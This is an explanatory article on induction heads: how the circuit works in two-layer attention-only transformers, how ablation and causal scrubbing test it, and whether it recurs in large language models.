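# Induction heads: does a circuit found in two-layer attention-only transformers recur in large language models?

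## Attention heads, in-context learning and the case for starting with small models

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that the model gives to B. For example, language models process text as fragments, and the name "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* is split into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, nothing earlier in the text shows what follows "urs". When it appears again, an induction head at the second "urs" attends to the "ley" that came after the first one and makes "ley" a more probable continuation. The same head would also continue a repeated string of random fragments.

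In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how an induction head operates by taking apart a two-layer transformer. Transformers are the kind of neural network that underlies current language models, and GPT-3, the OpenAI model the paper uses for comparison, has 96 layers. The question is whether the same circuit also exists in the models people use, and whether it does the same job there. The answer also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network's computations into steps that a person can follow. Research in this field often starts with toy models, which makes sense only if some of what researchers learn from them carries over to larger ones.

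### The parts of a transformer

The fragments, called *tokens*, are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the 2021 work. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it. The running vector at each position in the text is called the *residual stream*. It does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, in which one layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

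A standard layer has two parts. Several *attention heads*, working in parallel, move information from one position to another. An *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function to each number and projects the result back to the original length. With h for the residual stream, a layer first computes h′ = h + Attn(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

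At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It scores every position up to that point by taking the dot product of that position's key with the current position's query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. A head attends to a token when the token's position receives a large weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at the current position.

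W_Q and W_K only ever act as a pair, as do W_O and W_V, which lets us study a head as two halves. The *QK circuit* determines where the head attends, and the *OV circuit* determines how attending there affects the output. In the Dursley example, the OV circuit of an induction head has to copy, turning an attended "ley" into a higher score for "ley" as the next token. The QK circuit has to match the second "urs" with the position that holds "ley", which is harder because the token "ley" contains no information about the "urs" before it. Some earlier component must have added that information to the position, and in the two-layer model an earlier attention head does so.

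After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these into probabilities. The *loss* on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and 10.8 for an even spread over 50,000 tokens. Induction can raise the loss as well as lower it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the sequel to the 2021 paper, looked at the first "Mrs Potter" in the same Harry Potter passage. Both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" as induction heads formed during training, because they now gave too much probability to "D".

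### Why two layers and no MLPs

The models Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021 were *attention-only transformers*, which have no MLP layers. They left MLPs out partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of their work. Earlier reverse engineering had also concentrated on vision networks, which contain nothing like an attention head, so it helped to study heads in isolation. Leaving out MLPs also makes the mathematics far simpler. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens. One can then multiply out the weight matrices and write the model as a sum of separate paths from input to output, each of which can be inspected on its own. The nonlinear function inside an MLP would prevent this expansion.

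The plan was to start with the simplest possible model and add layers. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention heads adds patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind", where a word further back changes the odds of the next one. Induction heads appear with two layers, the fewest that let one head use another's output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is too few because, in a sequence A B … A, the head should copy B, but B and the second A start out with no information in common.

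That paper still uses two attention-only layers, with one head in each, on the grounds that MLPs are "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". But the task is synthetic, and the model only has to recall the label that was paired with an item. MLPs may still contribute to induction when a model processes ordinary prose.

Elhage and colleagues hoped to find "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks" that would apply to larger models too. They thought this was plausible because the attention heads in a full-sized transformer still read from and write to one residual stream and can still interact directly, so some circuits should consist almost entirely of heads. They had already looked at some large models and reported that these form many induction heads, which again depend on an earlier head that passes along the identity of the previous token. They also wrote that induction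 heads appear to be a central driver of in-context learning in models of all sizes.

The same paper acknowledges that the approach is limited because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the attention heads in a layer need four matrices with about d² entries each, and an MLP with 4d neurons needs two matrices with 4d² entries each, so the ratio of attention to MLP parameters is 4 to 8. Studying heads alone can explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLPs. Copying a token is also an easy case for this method, since it requires no stored facts. If the induction circuit also appears in models with MLPs, that is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about behaviours that rely more on MLPs.

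### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is, loosely, a model's ability to use what came earlier in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers measure it in two quite different ways, and a good part of the disagreement about induction heads comes from mixing them up.

One way to measure in-context learning is to track how much the loss falls as the context grows. The 500th token of a text is on average easier to predict than the 50th, because the model has more context to use. The *token-loss difference* is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, so a larger positive value means the model gains more from the extra context. The sign causes some confusion because Olsson and colleagues defined their "in-context learning score" as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which gives better models lower scores,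 but subtracted in the opposite order elsewhere in the paper. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used the positive version and proposed the name token-loss difference.

For most of training the value is about 0.4 nats, across many model sizes. Since e to the power 0.4 is about 1.5, the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. Position 500 is near the end of their 512-token contexts, and by position 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. They also warn against reading too much into the constant value. The loss at the 50th token falls during training, and reducing a lower loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder, so other mechanisms may help produce the same value later in training.

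*Few-shot accuracy* is the more familiar measure. Each prompt contains worked examples of a task followed by a new item, and the researcher counts how often the model completes that item correctly. Yin and Steinhardt used ten examples per prompt. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, the new country's capital has normally not appeared in the prompt, so a head that copies literal tokens cannot supply it. The head may still help in other ways, but induction is linked much less directly to few-shot accuracy than to falling loss.

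Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss as their measure of in-context learning because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, and they assumed that it correlates with task performance on average. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two measures in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that removing a given set of heads could worsen one measure with little effect on the other. Evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning by one measure is therefore not evidence that they produce it by the other.

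### Ablation and activation patching

A head's attention pattern shows where the head attends, but not whether the model's output depends on that head. To find out, researchers intervene. They run the model, replace an intermediate result (an *activation*, such as the output of one head), let the computation continue, and compare the final output with that of an undisturbed run. They may compare the loss, the logit of the correct token, or the accuracy on a task.

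*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The crudest version replaces a head's output with zeros, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists Olsson and colleagues among those who used it. But zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head always adds roughly the same vector and later layers have adapted to it, zeroing the head also removes that constant and can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, which removes only what varies from text to text. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on some other text.

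*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another to test what information it carries. For example, two prompts might be identical except that an earlier "D", "urs" is followed by "ley" in the first and "ton" in the second. If copying an induction head's output from the second run into the first shifts the model's prediction from "ley" towards "ton", the head was carrying the identity of the copied token. Ablation with zeros or averages is a special case of this method, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes. Path patching replaces only a single connection between two components, which makes it suitable for testing how components are connected.

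These results are all less conclusive than they sound. A small effect does not prove that a head does nothing, because other components may compensate after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of self-repair. A large effect can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews work in which the outcome depended on the replacement value, the metric or the reference texts, and cites a case where patching changed behaviour by activating a dormant pathway. A sensible minimum is to compare the targeted ablation with an ablation of the same number of randomly chosen heads and measure how much more it harms performance.

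### Behaviour, wiring and role

Universality is the hypothesis that the same circuits appear in different models. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which models converge on the same algorithm but may encode it differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. The weak version is the relevant one for induction heads. It still combines the claims that Elhage and colleagues made about large models in 2021, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

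The weakest claim is that large models contain heads that behave like induction heads. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and its output raises that token's logit. They chose this definition because reading a mechanism off the weights is much harder in models with MLPs and many layers. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly come next. It would count against recurrence if large models had no heads that did both things well above chance, or if ablating every such head left the models just as good at repeating sequences.

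A head can pass that test and still be built differently inside. In the two-layer model, a previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction head. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that a second algorithm is available to models whose residual stream contains position information, so other wiring could produce the same behaviour. If ablating a large model's previous-token heads left its induction heads matching as before, the wiring would not have recurred. The same would be true if the crucial information reached the induction heads through their queries or from an MLP. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but that its core principle stays the same.

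The claim that induction heads play the same role in large models is the most ambitious and the easiest to overstate. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues used ablations to attribute almost all of the token-loss difference to induction heads. If the role recurs, the share in large models should be comparable, but they had no ablations for their full-scale models. They grade the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" in large ones. It would count against the claim if ablating induction heads harmed a large model little more than ablating random heads.

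*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The heads with the largest effect on few-shot prompts included induction heads, but also others that do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the heads that encode which task the examples demonstrate. In models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as much as it did when they removed random heads. However, induction heads mattered more than the task-encoding heads for the token-loss difference in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew.

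## How an induction head works in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues first studied one-layer models, which can copy tokens from earlier in the text but cannot do induction. Their two-layer circuit is easiest to understand by comparison with these models, because the comparison shows what the second layer adds.

### What one layer of heads can do

In a one-layer attention-only model, information reaches the output in two ways. The current token's vector can pass straight down the residual stream, which gives the model *bigram* statistics, the odds that one token directly follows another. A head can also bring in information from an earlier position. Elhage and colleagues write the whole model as a sum of these paths:

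T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The matrix W_E converts tokens into vectors, W_U converts the final vectors into logits, and W_OV is the product W_O W_V. A^h holds the attention weights of head h. The term to the left of ⊗ describes what happens across positions, and the term to its right describes what happens to the vector at each position. The identity Id on the left means no information moves between positions.

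The attention weights depend on another product, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, where W_QK stands for W_Q^T W_K. Each head can therefore be described by two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. The QK table contains a score for how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token. The OV table gives an attended token's effect on the logit of every possible next token.

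Together, the tables describe *skip-trigrams*, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one change the odds of the next. The models learned, for example, to follow "Israel … K" with "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Because the two tables are separate, a head cannot adjust one three-token combination independently of the others. If it promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

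Most heads in one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying, and in one model 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads. A copying head's OV table raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, and its QK table restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. A one-layer model can so reuse a word from earlier in the text, but only where its training data make that word likely.

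Some heads do something close to induction with the name "Ralph". The tokeniser treats the name as a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits it into "R" and "alph". When these heads reach "R", they attend to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token. They can do this only because the tables contain entries for that particular name, so the method doesn't work on a string of random tokens.

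The tables also describe the model less completely than they seem to. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token attends less to the others. *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that this competition lets a single layer compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Suppose the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the last letter. Knowing only the first letter, or only the second, leaves T and F equally likely. But one head can attend to B whenever B is present and write nothing, and otherwise attend to C or D and write T or F. Another head covers the texts that begin with B. One of the 2021 paper's authors replied that he had always thought of skip-trigrams as competing for attention, but had not realised that this could produce such behaviour.

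### Why one layer is not enough for induction

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two positions depends on the tokens at those positions, and perhaps on where the positions are, but not on the neighbouring tokens. Induction requires information about a neighbouring token. For example, an induction head should predict B after the text A B C D A, because B followed the earlier A, and D after C B A D A. Both texts contain the same five tokens, so a one-layer head that ignores position gives those tokens the same scores, averages the same values and produces the same output. It therefore can't predict the right token for both texts.

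A head that does use position can tell the two texts apart, so this argument alone does not rule out a one-layer solution. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a bound that holds for any way of encoding position. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer can do this for texts of length n only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m the length of the model's vectors and p the number of bits of precision. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and a precision that grows with the logarithm of n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the text is long.

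The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice does not know which one, and only she may send a message. She must send at least k bits, which is a standard result. The transformer's input text lists Alice's bits in order, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants, a zero before every other bit, and another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A model that can do induction will output the 0 that came after the earlier question mark, which is Bob's answer.

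The output of a head at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens. Since no score depends on a token's neighbours, Alice can work out the contribution of her own tokens without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She sends Bob the average over her tokens and their total weight, and he combines these with the contribution of his own tokens. The message for all heads has a length proportional to h × m × p. Alice and Bob need at least k bits, so this length cannot be much smaller than k.

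The theorem describes how size must grow with text length, and it does not rule out induction in every one-layer model that people train. Typical models in the 2021 paper had 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and a context of 2,048 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, h × m × p is about 147,000, far more than 2,048. The theorem does not specify its constant, but a product that large may well be enough for a one-layer solution. The theorem does show that such a solution would be very inefficient. Training may also fail to find it. Sanford and colleagues mention experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which two-layer models learned the task but one-layer models were difficult to train on it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand for chosen tasks, cites the same kind of bound as the reason its induction head needs more than one layer.

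### How two heads do it together

One-layer models already contain both parts that induction requires. They have copying heads and a few heads that attend mainly by position, including one that attends to the current or the previous token. But heads in the same layer run in parallel, so none can use another's output. In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first.

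An earlier head's output can feed a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the two heads behave like a single head, called a *virtual attention head*. For example, a head that attends to the previous clause and a head that attends to a clause's subject could together fetch the subject of the previous clause. The simplest form of induction uses only K-composition.

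In the Dursley example, the circuit starts at the first "ley". A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a vector for "urs" to the residual stream at "ley". The position now holds both the token "ley" and the information that "urs" came before it, because a head can write to dimensions that the token itself hardly uses.

When the model reaches the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from that token. Its key at each earlier position comes from what the previous-token head wrote there, which is the token one step further back. The query therefore matches the key at "ley", which follows the first "urs", and the head attends there. The OV circuit then reads the token at that position and raises the logit of "ley". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text.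 That token's value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the output.

The previous-token head needs positional information, which the models provide by adding a pattern of sine waves to the queries and keys. Shifting this pattern by one position is the same as rotating it, and a head can build that rotation into W_Q and W_K. The models never add the pattern to the residual stream. *Induction heads illustrated* explains that heads can therefore use positions to determine where they attend but cannot pass them on to other tokens. This rules out the position-based alternative to this circuit, unless the model can reconstruct the positions.

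*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs can perform basic induction. It notes that the first layer can use only the tokens' positions and the second only their identities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found the same division in a trained model with 32 tokens and 32 positions, small enough to display all its weights. In the first layer, the large weights lay just off the diagonal of the position table, so each position attended to the one before it. In the second layer, they connected the current token with the token that the first layer had retrieved. The weights contained some noise, but this structure dominated.

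### The induction term in the attention score

The same circuit can be read from the formula for the second layer's attention scores. Let t_j be the token at position j. If the previous-token head attends fully to the position before, and we leave out the other first-layer heads, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

x_j = W_E t_j + W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1)

The induction head at position i attends to position j with the score x_i^T W_QK x_j. Multiplied out, this is a sum with one term for every pairing of something on the query side with something on the key side. In a full model with 12 first-layer heads, each side has 13 parts (the token itself and the output of each head), which makes 169 terms. The one responsible for induction is

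t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

Elhage and colleagues write it as Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W. Id, on the query side, means that the query comes only from the current token. A^prev, on the key side, is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which has moved each token's identity one position forward before the induction head forms its keys. W is the matrix in the brackets, another table with a row and a column for every token. It scores how well the current token matches the token just before position j. For induction, W should have high scores on its diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

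This term does not depend on B. W compares one A with another, and the OV circuit copies whatever token is in the next position. The model does not need to have seen A and B together in training, whereas a skip-trigram needs an entry for those particular tokens. Olsson and colleagues add that some induction heads may still specialise in certain kinds of tokens, so the heads treat A and B largely, but perhaps not entirely, independently.

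### A worked example

Suppose the head can attend to 100 positions, and just one of them holds a token that followed A. If the score at that position is 8 higher than at the other 99, which are all equal, the softmax gives it a weight of

e^8 / (e^8 + 99) = 2,981 / 3,080 ≈ 0.97

With a margin of 4, the weight is 54.6 / 153.6, or about 0.36, and nearly two thirds of the attention goes to irrelevant tokens. W therefore has to give the right position a much higher score than the others, and the margin must increase with the length of the text. At 2,048 positions, a margin of 8 gives the match a weight of only 0.59, and it takes a margin of about 11 to restore it to 0.97.

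The effect on the prediction also depends on the OV circuit. Suppose full attention to a token raises its logit by 6. An attention weight of 0.97 then raises the logit by 5.8, which multiplies the token's odds by about 330. A weight of 0.36 raises it by 2.1, which multiplies the odds by about 8.

Now suppose that B followed A twice and C followed it once. Three positions match, and if each has a margin of 8, they share 0.99 of the attention: 0.66 goes to the two positions with B and 0.33 to the one with C. These weights are proportional to how often each token followed A, but the resulting probabilities may not be. The logit of B rises by about 2 more than that of C, so if their logits were equal before, B is now about seven times as probable as C, although it followed A only twice as often. The odds would be two to one if full attention raised a logit by 2.1 instead of 6.

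A model can learn to get such frequencies right during training. In *Attention with Markov*, the training texts were Markov chains, sequences in which the odds of each token depend only on the token before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads that estimate these odds from the current text. Single-layer models could only learn fixed odds and often got stuck predicting each token's overall frequency.

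In the task that Sanford and colleagues define, only the most recent match counts, not the frequencies, so the model should predict C if C came last. A head could approximate this by scoring recent positions slightly higher. If the match at C scores 1 higher than the two at B, its share of the attention on the three matches rises from 0.33 to 0.58.

The model could also use more than one preceding token. Suppose the text now ends in X A. If X A was followed by C earlier, and the two Bs followed A only when a different token came before it, then C is probably the better guess. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with an additional head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer strings. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction over any fixed number of preceding tokens, whereas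 earlier constructions needed three.

### How Elhage and colleagues checked the account

They began by looking for heads that work together. If a second-layer head reads from the directions that a first-layer head writes to, the product of their matrices should be large. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and divided by the norms of the separate matrices. For K-composition between heads h1 and h2, the formula is

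‖W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1‖ / (‖W_QK^h2‖ × ‖W_OV^h1‖)

They then subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. Only one strong connection appeared to remain. A single first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, fed the keys of several second-layer heads. Most other heads seemed to work alone, like additional skip-trigram heads.

They later reported that this figure was wrong. To speed up large matrix products, their software changed the order of the factors, which preserves a product's eigenvalues but changes its Frobenius norm. The faulty measure happened to respond very strongly to the connection that induction requires and to filter out others. The corrected figure still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. In the comments on the LessWrong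 post, the 2021 author acknowledged that they had misunderstood the induction heads in this model. They had picked the model because it looked like the simplest example of heads composing, and never meant it to be representative.

Even a correct norm measures only how strongly two heads interact, not whether the QK circuit matches identical tokens and the OV circuit copies them. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to check this. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only scales, so that Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In an OV circuit, an eigenvector is a weighted mix of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this mix makes the same mix more probable. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A matrix that copies tokens should have mostly positive ones, and so should a QK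 matrix that matches a token with itself.

The induction heads all had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the QK and OV circuits. For the QK circuit, the test used the term that passes through the previous-token head. This seems circular, because the authors first noticed these heads by their K-composition. They respond that a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues, and that K-composition did not require the OV circuits to have positive ones.

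A known weakness of the test is that a matrix can pass it without copying every token. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, and attending to the first changes their logits by −1 and +3, while attending to the second changes them by −2 and +4. The matrix with these columns has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token makes that token less probable. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the same total as its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show only that it copies on average. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof, and report that the eigenvalues agreed with manual inspection and with other possible definitions of copying.

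"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Such text lacks the statistical patterns that a one-layer copying head would rely on, but the induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. This is the strongest evidence that they follow a general rule.

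V-composition could still have mattered, because each virtual attention head might have a small effect but a model has many of them. To check, the researchers ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with these patterns fixed, saving the heads' outputs instead of adding them to the residual stream, so only the direct path from token to prediction remained. In the next run they added the outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one head, and a further run allowed paths through two. Adding the paths through two heads changed the loss little. The fixed patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so this result concerns only V-composition.

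Paths through a single second-layer head appeared to matter more than paths through a single first-layer head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same more directly in models trained on a synthetic task, where the first-layer heads contributed almost entirely through the induction heads. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98% when the researchers cut the first-layer heads' direct path to the output but left their effect on the second layer intact.

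### How much of the behaviour the account explains

These tests don't measure how much of the heads' behavior depends on the simple circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that can. Researchers state which parts of a computation matter, then replace the activations everywhere else with activations from an unrelated text, a technique called resample ablation. If the description is complete, the loss should stay the same.

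*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. The test covered only positions where induction tends to help for the current token, and the loss there was 0.160. When the two induction heads received an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the heads' contribution, and the score for each version of the account is the share of that difference that remains.

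The simple account makes three claims about this model. The queries of the induction heads come only from the current token, their keys only from the previous-token head, and their values only from the token they attend to. With all three imposed at once, 35% of the contribution survived. The researchers then made the account less strict in stages:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
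|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

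The low score for queries is the most surprising, since in the simple account they represent little more than the current token. Three first-layer heads explain much of the gap. They often attend to every copy of the current token in the text. All copies have the same vector at that stage, so the heads produce almost the same output as if they attended to the current token alone. This output represents the same token in a slightly different form, and the induction head's query relies on that form. This is technically Q-composition, but it adds little information, so the algorithm can stay the same while the wiring becomes more complicated.

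Other gaps do point to a different algorithm. Allowing the last three tokens raised the combined score from 62% to 76%, which suggests that the heads respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've been", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". At a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself, and after "a" or "an" it tends to attend two tokens back. These exceptions may help the model match words in ordinary prose, where punctuation and articles often come between them.

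Given the 35% result, the researchers call the simple account "quite incorrect" for these heads, but they also write that the result did not surprise them and that some of the induction-heads researchers had guessed roughly the right number. The 2021 author objected to people citing the result against the original paper, which had described the single K-composition term as the minimal way to build an induction head and had said that other induction heads could match longer strings. The objection seems fair for the general idea of shifting, matching and copying. It is less convincing for the claim that one connection explained the heads in the analysed model, a claim the corrected figure also undermines.

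The scores are not true proportions and can fall below zero or exceed 100%. They also drop when the test covers every token instead of a selection that favours induction. The researchers think the heads probably do other things besides induction, which may partly explain the drop. The 2021 author looked informally at many examples, and his impression is that most such heads mainly do induction, though he accepts that they may have minor functions as well. Nobody in that exchange had measured how large those other functions are in the two-layer models.

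## Detecting induction heads in larger models and checking their wiring

In a two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, each side of an induction head's attention score has 13 parts, so the score has 169 terms. In a third layer, each side has 169 parts, which makes 28,561 terms, and every further layer multiplies the count by 169. MLPs are a more basic obstacle. They are nonlinear, so their output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of their outputs for each input, and the terms no longer separate. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers.

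This is why they defined the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The 2021 paper had used the name rather loosely, for heads with several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

### The prefix-matching and copying scores

To measure matching, researchers draw N random tokens and write the sequence twice after a start token. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives, when a token appears for the second time, to the token that followed it the first time. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) defines it as

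PM = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(t, t − N + 1), summed over t from N + 1 to 2N − 1

a(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to position j, and the start token is at position 0. With N = 50, the first random token appears again at position 51, and the formula uses the attention weight from position 51 to position 2, which holds the second random token. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

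The details vary between papers. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, left out the most and least common tokens, and averaged over 10 sequences. Yin and Steinhardt repeated 50 tokens once and averaged over 1,000 sequences.

Olsson and colleagues computed the copying score on a sequence of 25 random tokens without repetition. They multiplied the vector that a head adds to the residual stream by W_U, ignoring later layers, to get the head's direct effect on each logit. They then subtracted the mean, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, and set negative values to zero. The score depends on how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token rather than to the other tokens in the sequence. It runs from −1, if the head raises only the other tokens' logits, to 1, if it raises only the attended token's. Because the score covers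 only the direct effect, a head can score too low if later layers turn its output into a copy.

In small attention-only models, both scores agree well with measurements of the weights. The copying score correlates with the share of positive eigenvalues in the OV circuit. The prefix-matching score correlates with the sum of the eigenvalues of W, the matrix in the induction term that compares the current token with the one before the attended position. This agreement is a good reason to trust the scores in small models, but checking it requires analyzing the weights, which becomes very difficult in large models.

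### What a high score leaves open

A head can look back to the right token without the two-layer circuit. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a model with 51 million parameters on children's stories, some of which contained a codeword that the model later had to recall. In one training run, removing four heads in the first layer reduced recall accuracy from 84% to 15%. Because these heads were in the first layer, they could not have used an earlier head's output to identify the token before the codeword. But the codewords came from a fixed list of 512, so the heads could learn to look for those words directly. Testing with random tokens from the whole vocabulary makes this shortcut much harder but does not show how a head finds the match.

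The scores also form a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on a cut-off. Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset of heads far above chance, but the distribution was less sharp in their full-size models than in the small ones. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score as induction heads. That gives one in Pythia-70M (48 heads) and about 20 in Llama 2 7B (1,024 heads), regardless of how well those heads do induction.

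Many studies also leave out the copying score. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that an induction head should both match and copy, but selects its top 50 heads by prefix matching alone. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that helped form them, found that a score based only on matching was worse at identifying those examples than one that included the head's output.

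*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score above the 95th percentile for both matching and copying. Each cutoff admitted about 51 of the model's 1,024 heads, but only seven passed both. Two or three would be expected if the scores were unrelated. So the scores are related, but most of the strongest matching heads are not among the strongest copying heads. Some of these matching heads may copy moderately well or act through later layers, and others lower the probability of the token they attend to.

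### Which models have induction heads

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, including a series of six standard transformers from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer, and in some one-layer models with a modified architecture. Their position changed with model size. In attention-only models they formed in the last layer, and in five- and six-layer models with MLPs they formed mostly in the second-to-last. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half. A large model can therefore process the result of induction through many more layers, so the two-layer model is misleading in making induction look like the last step before the output.

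Outside researchers also found such heads in public models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported testing GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B on a repeated paragraph of *Harry Potter*. In each model, he found a head that attended from nearly every token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found a small set of heads in OPT-66B that can both match prefixes and copy.

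| Models | Parameters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard transformers (Olsson and colleagues) | 13 million to 13 billion | Matching and copying | Present at every size, mostly in the first half of the largest models |
| Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 (Yin and Steinhardt) | 70 million to 7 billion | Matching, top 2% | Mostly in early-middle layers |
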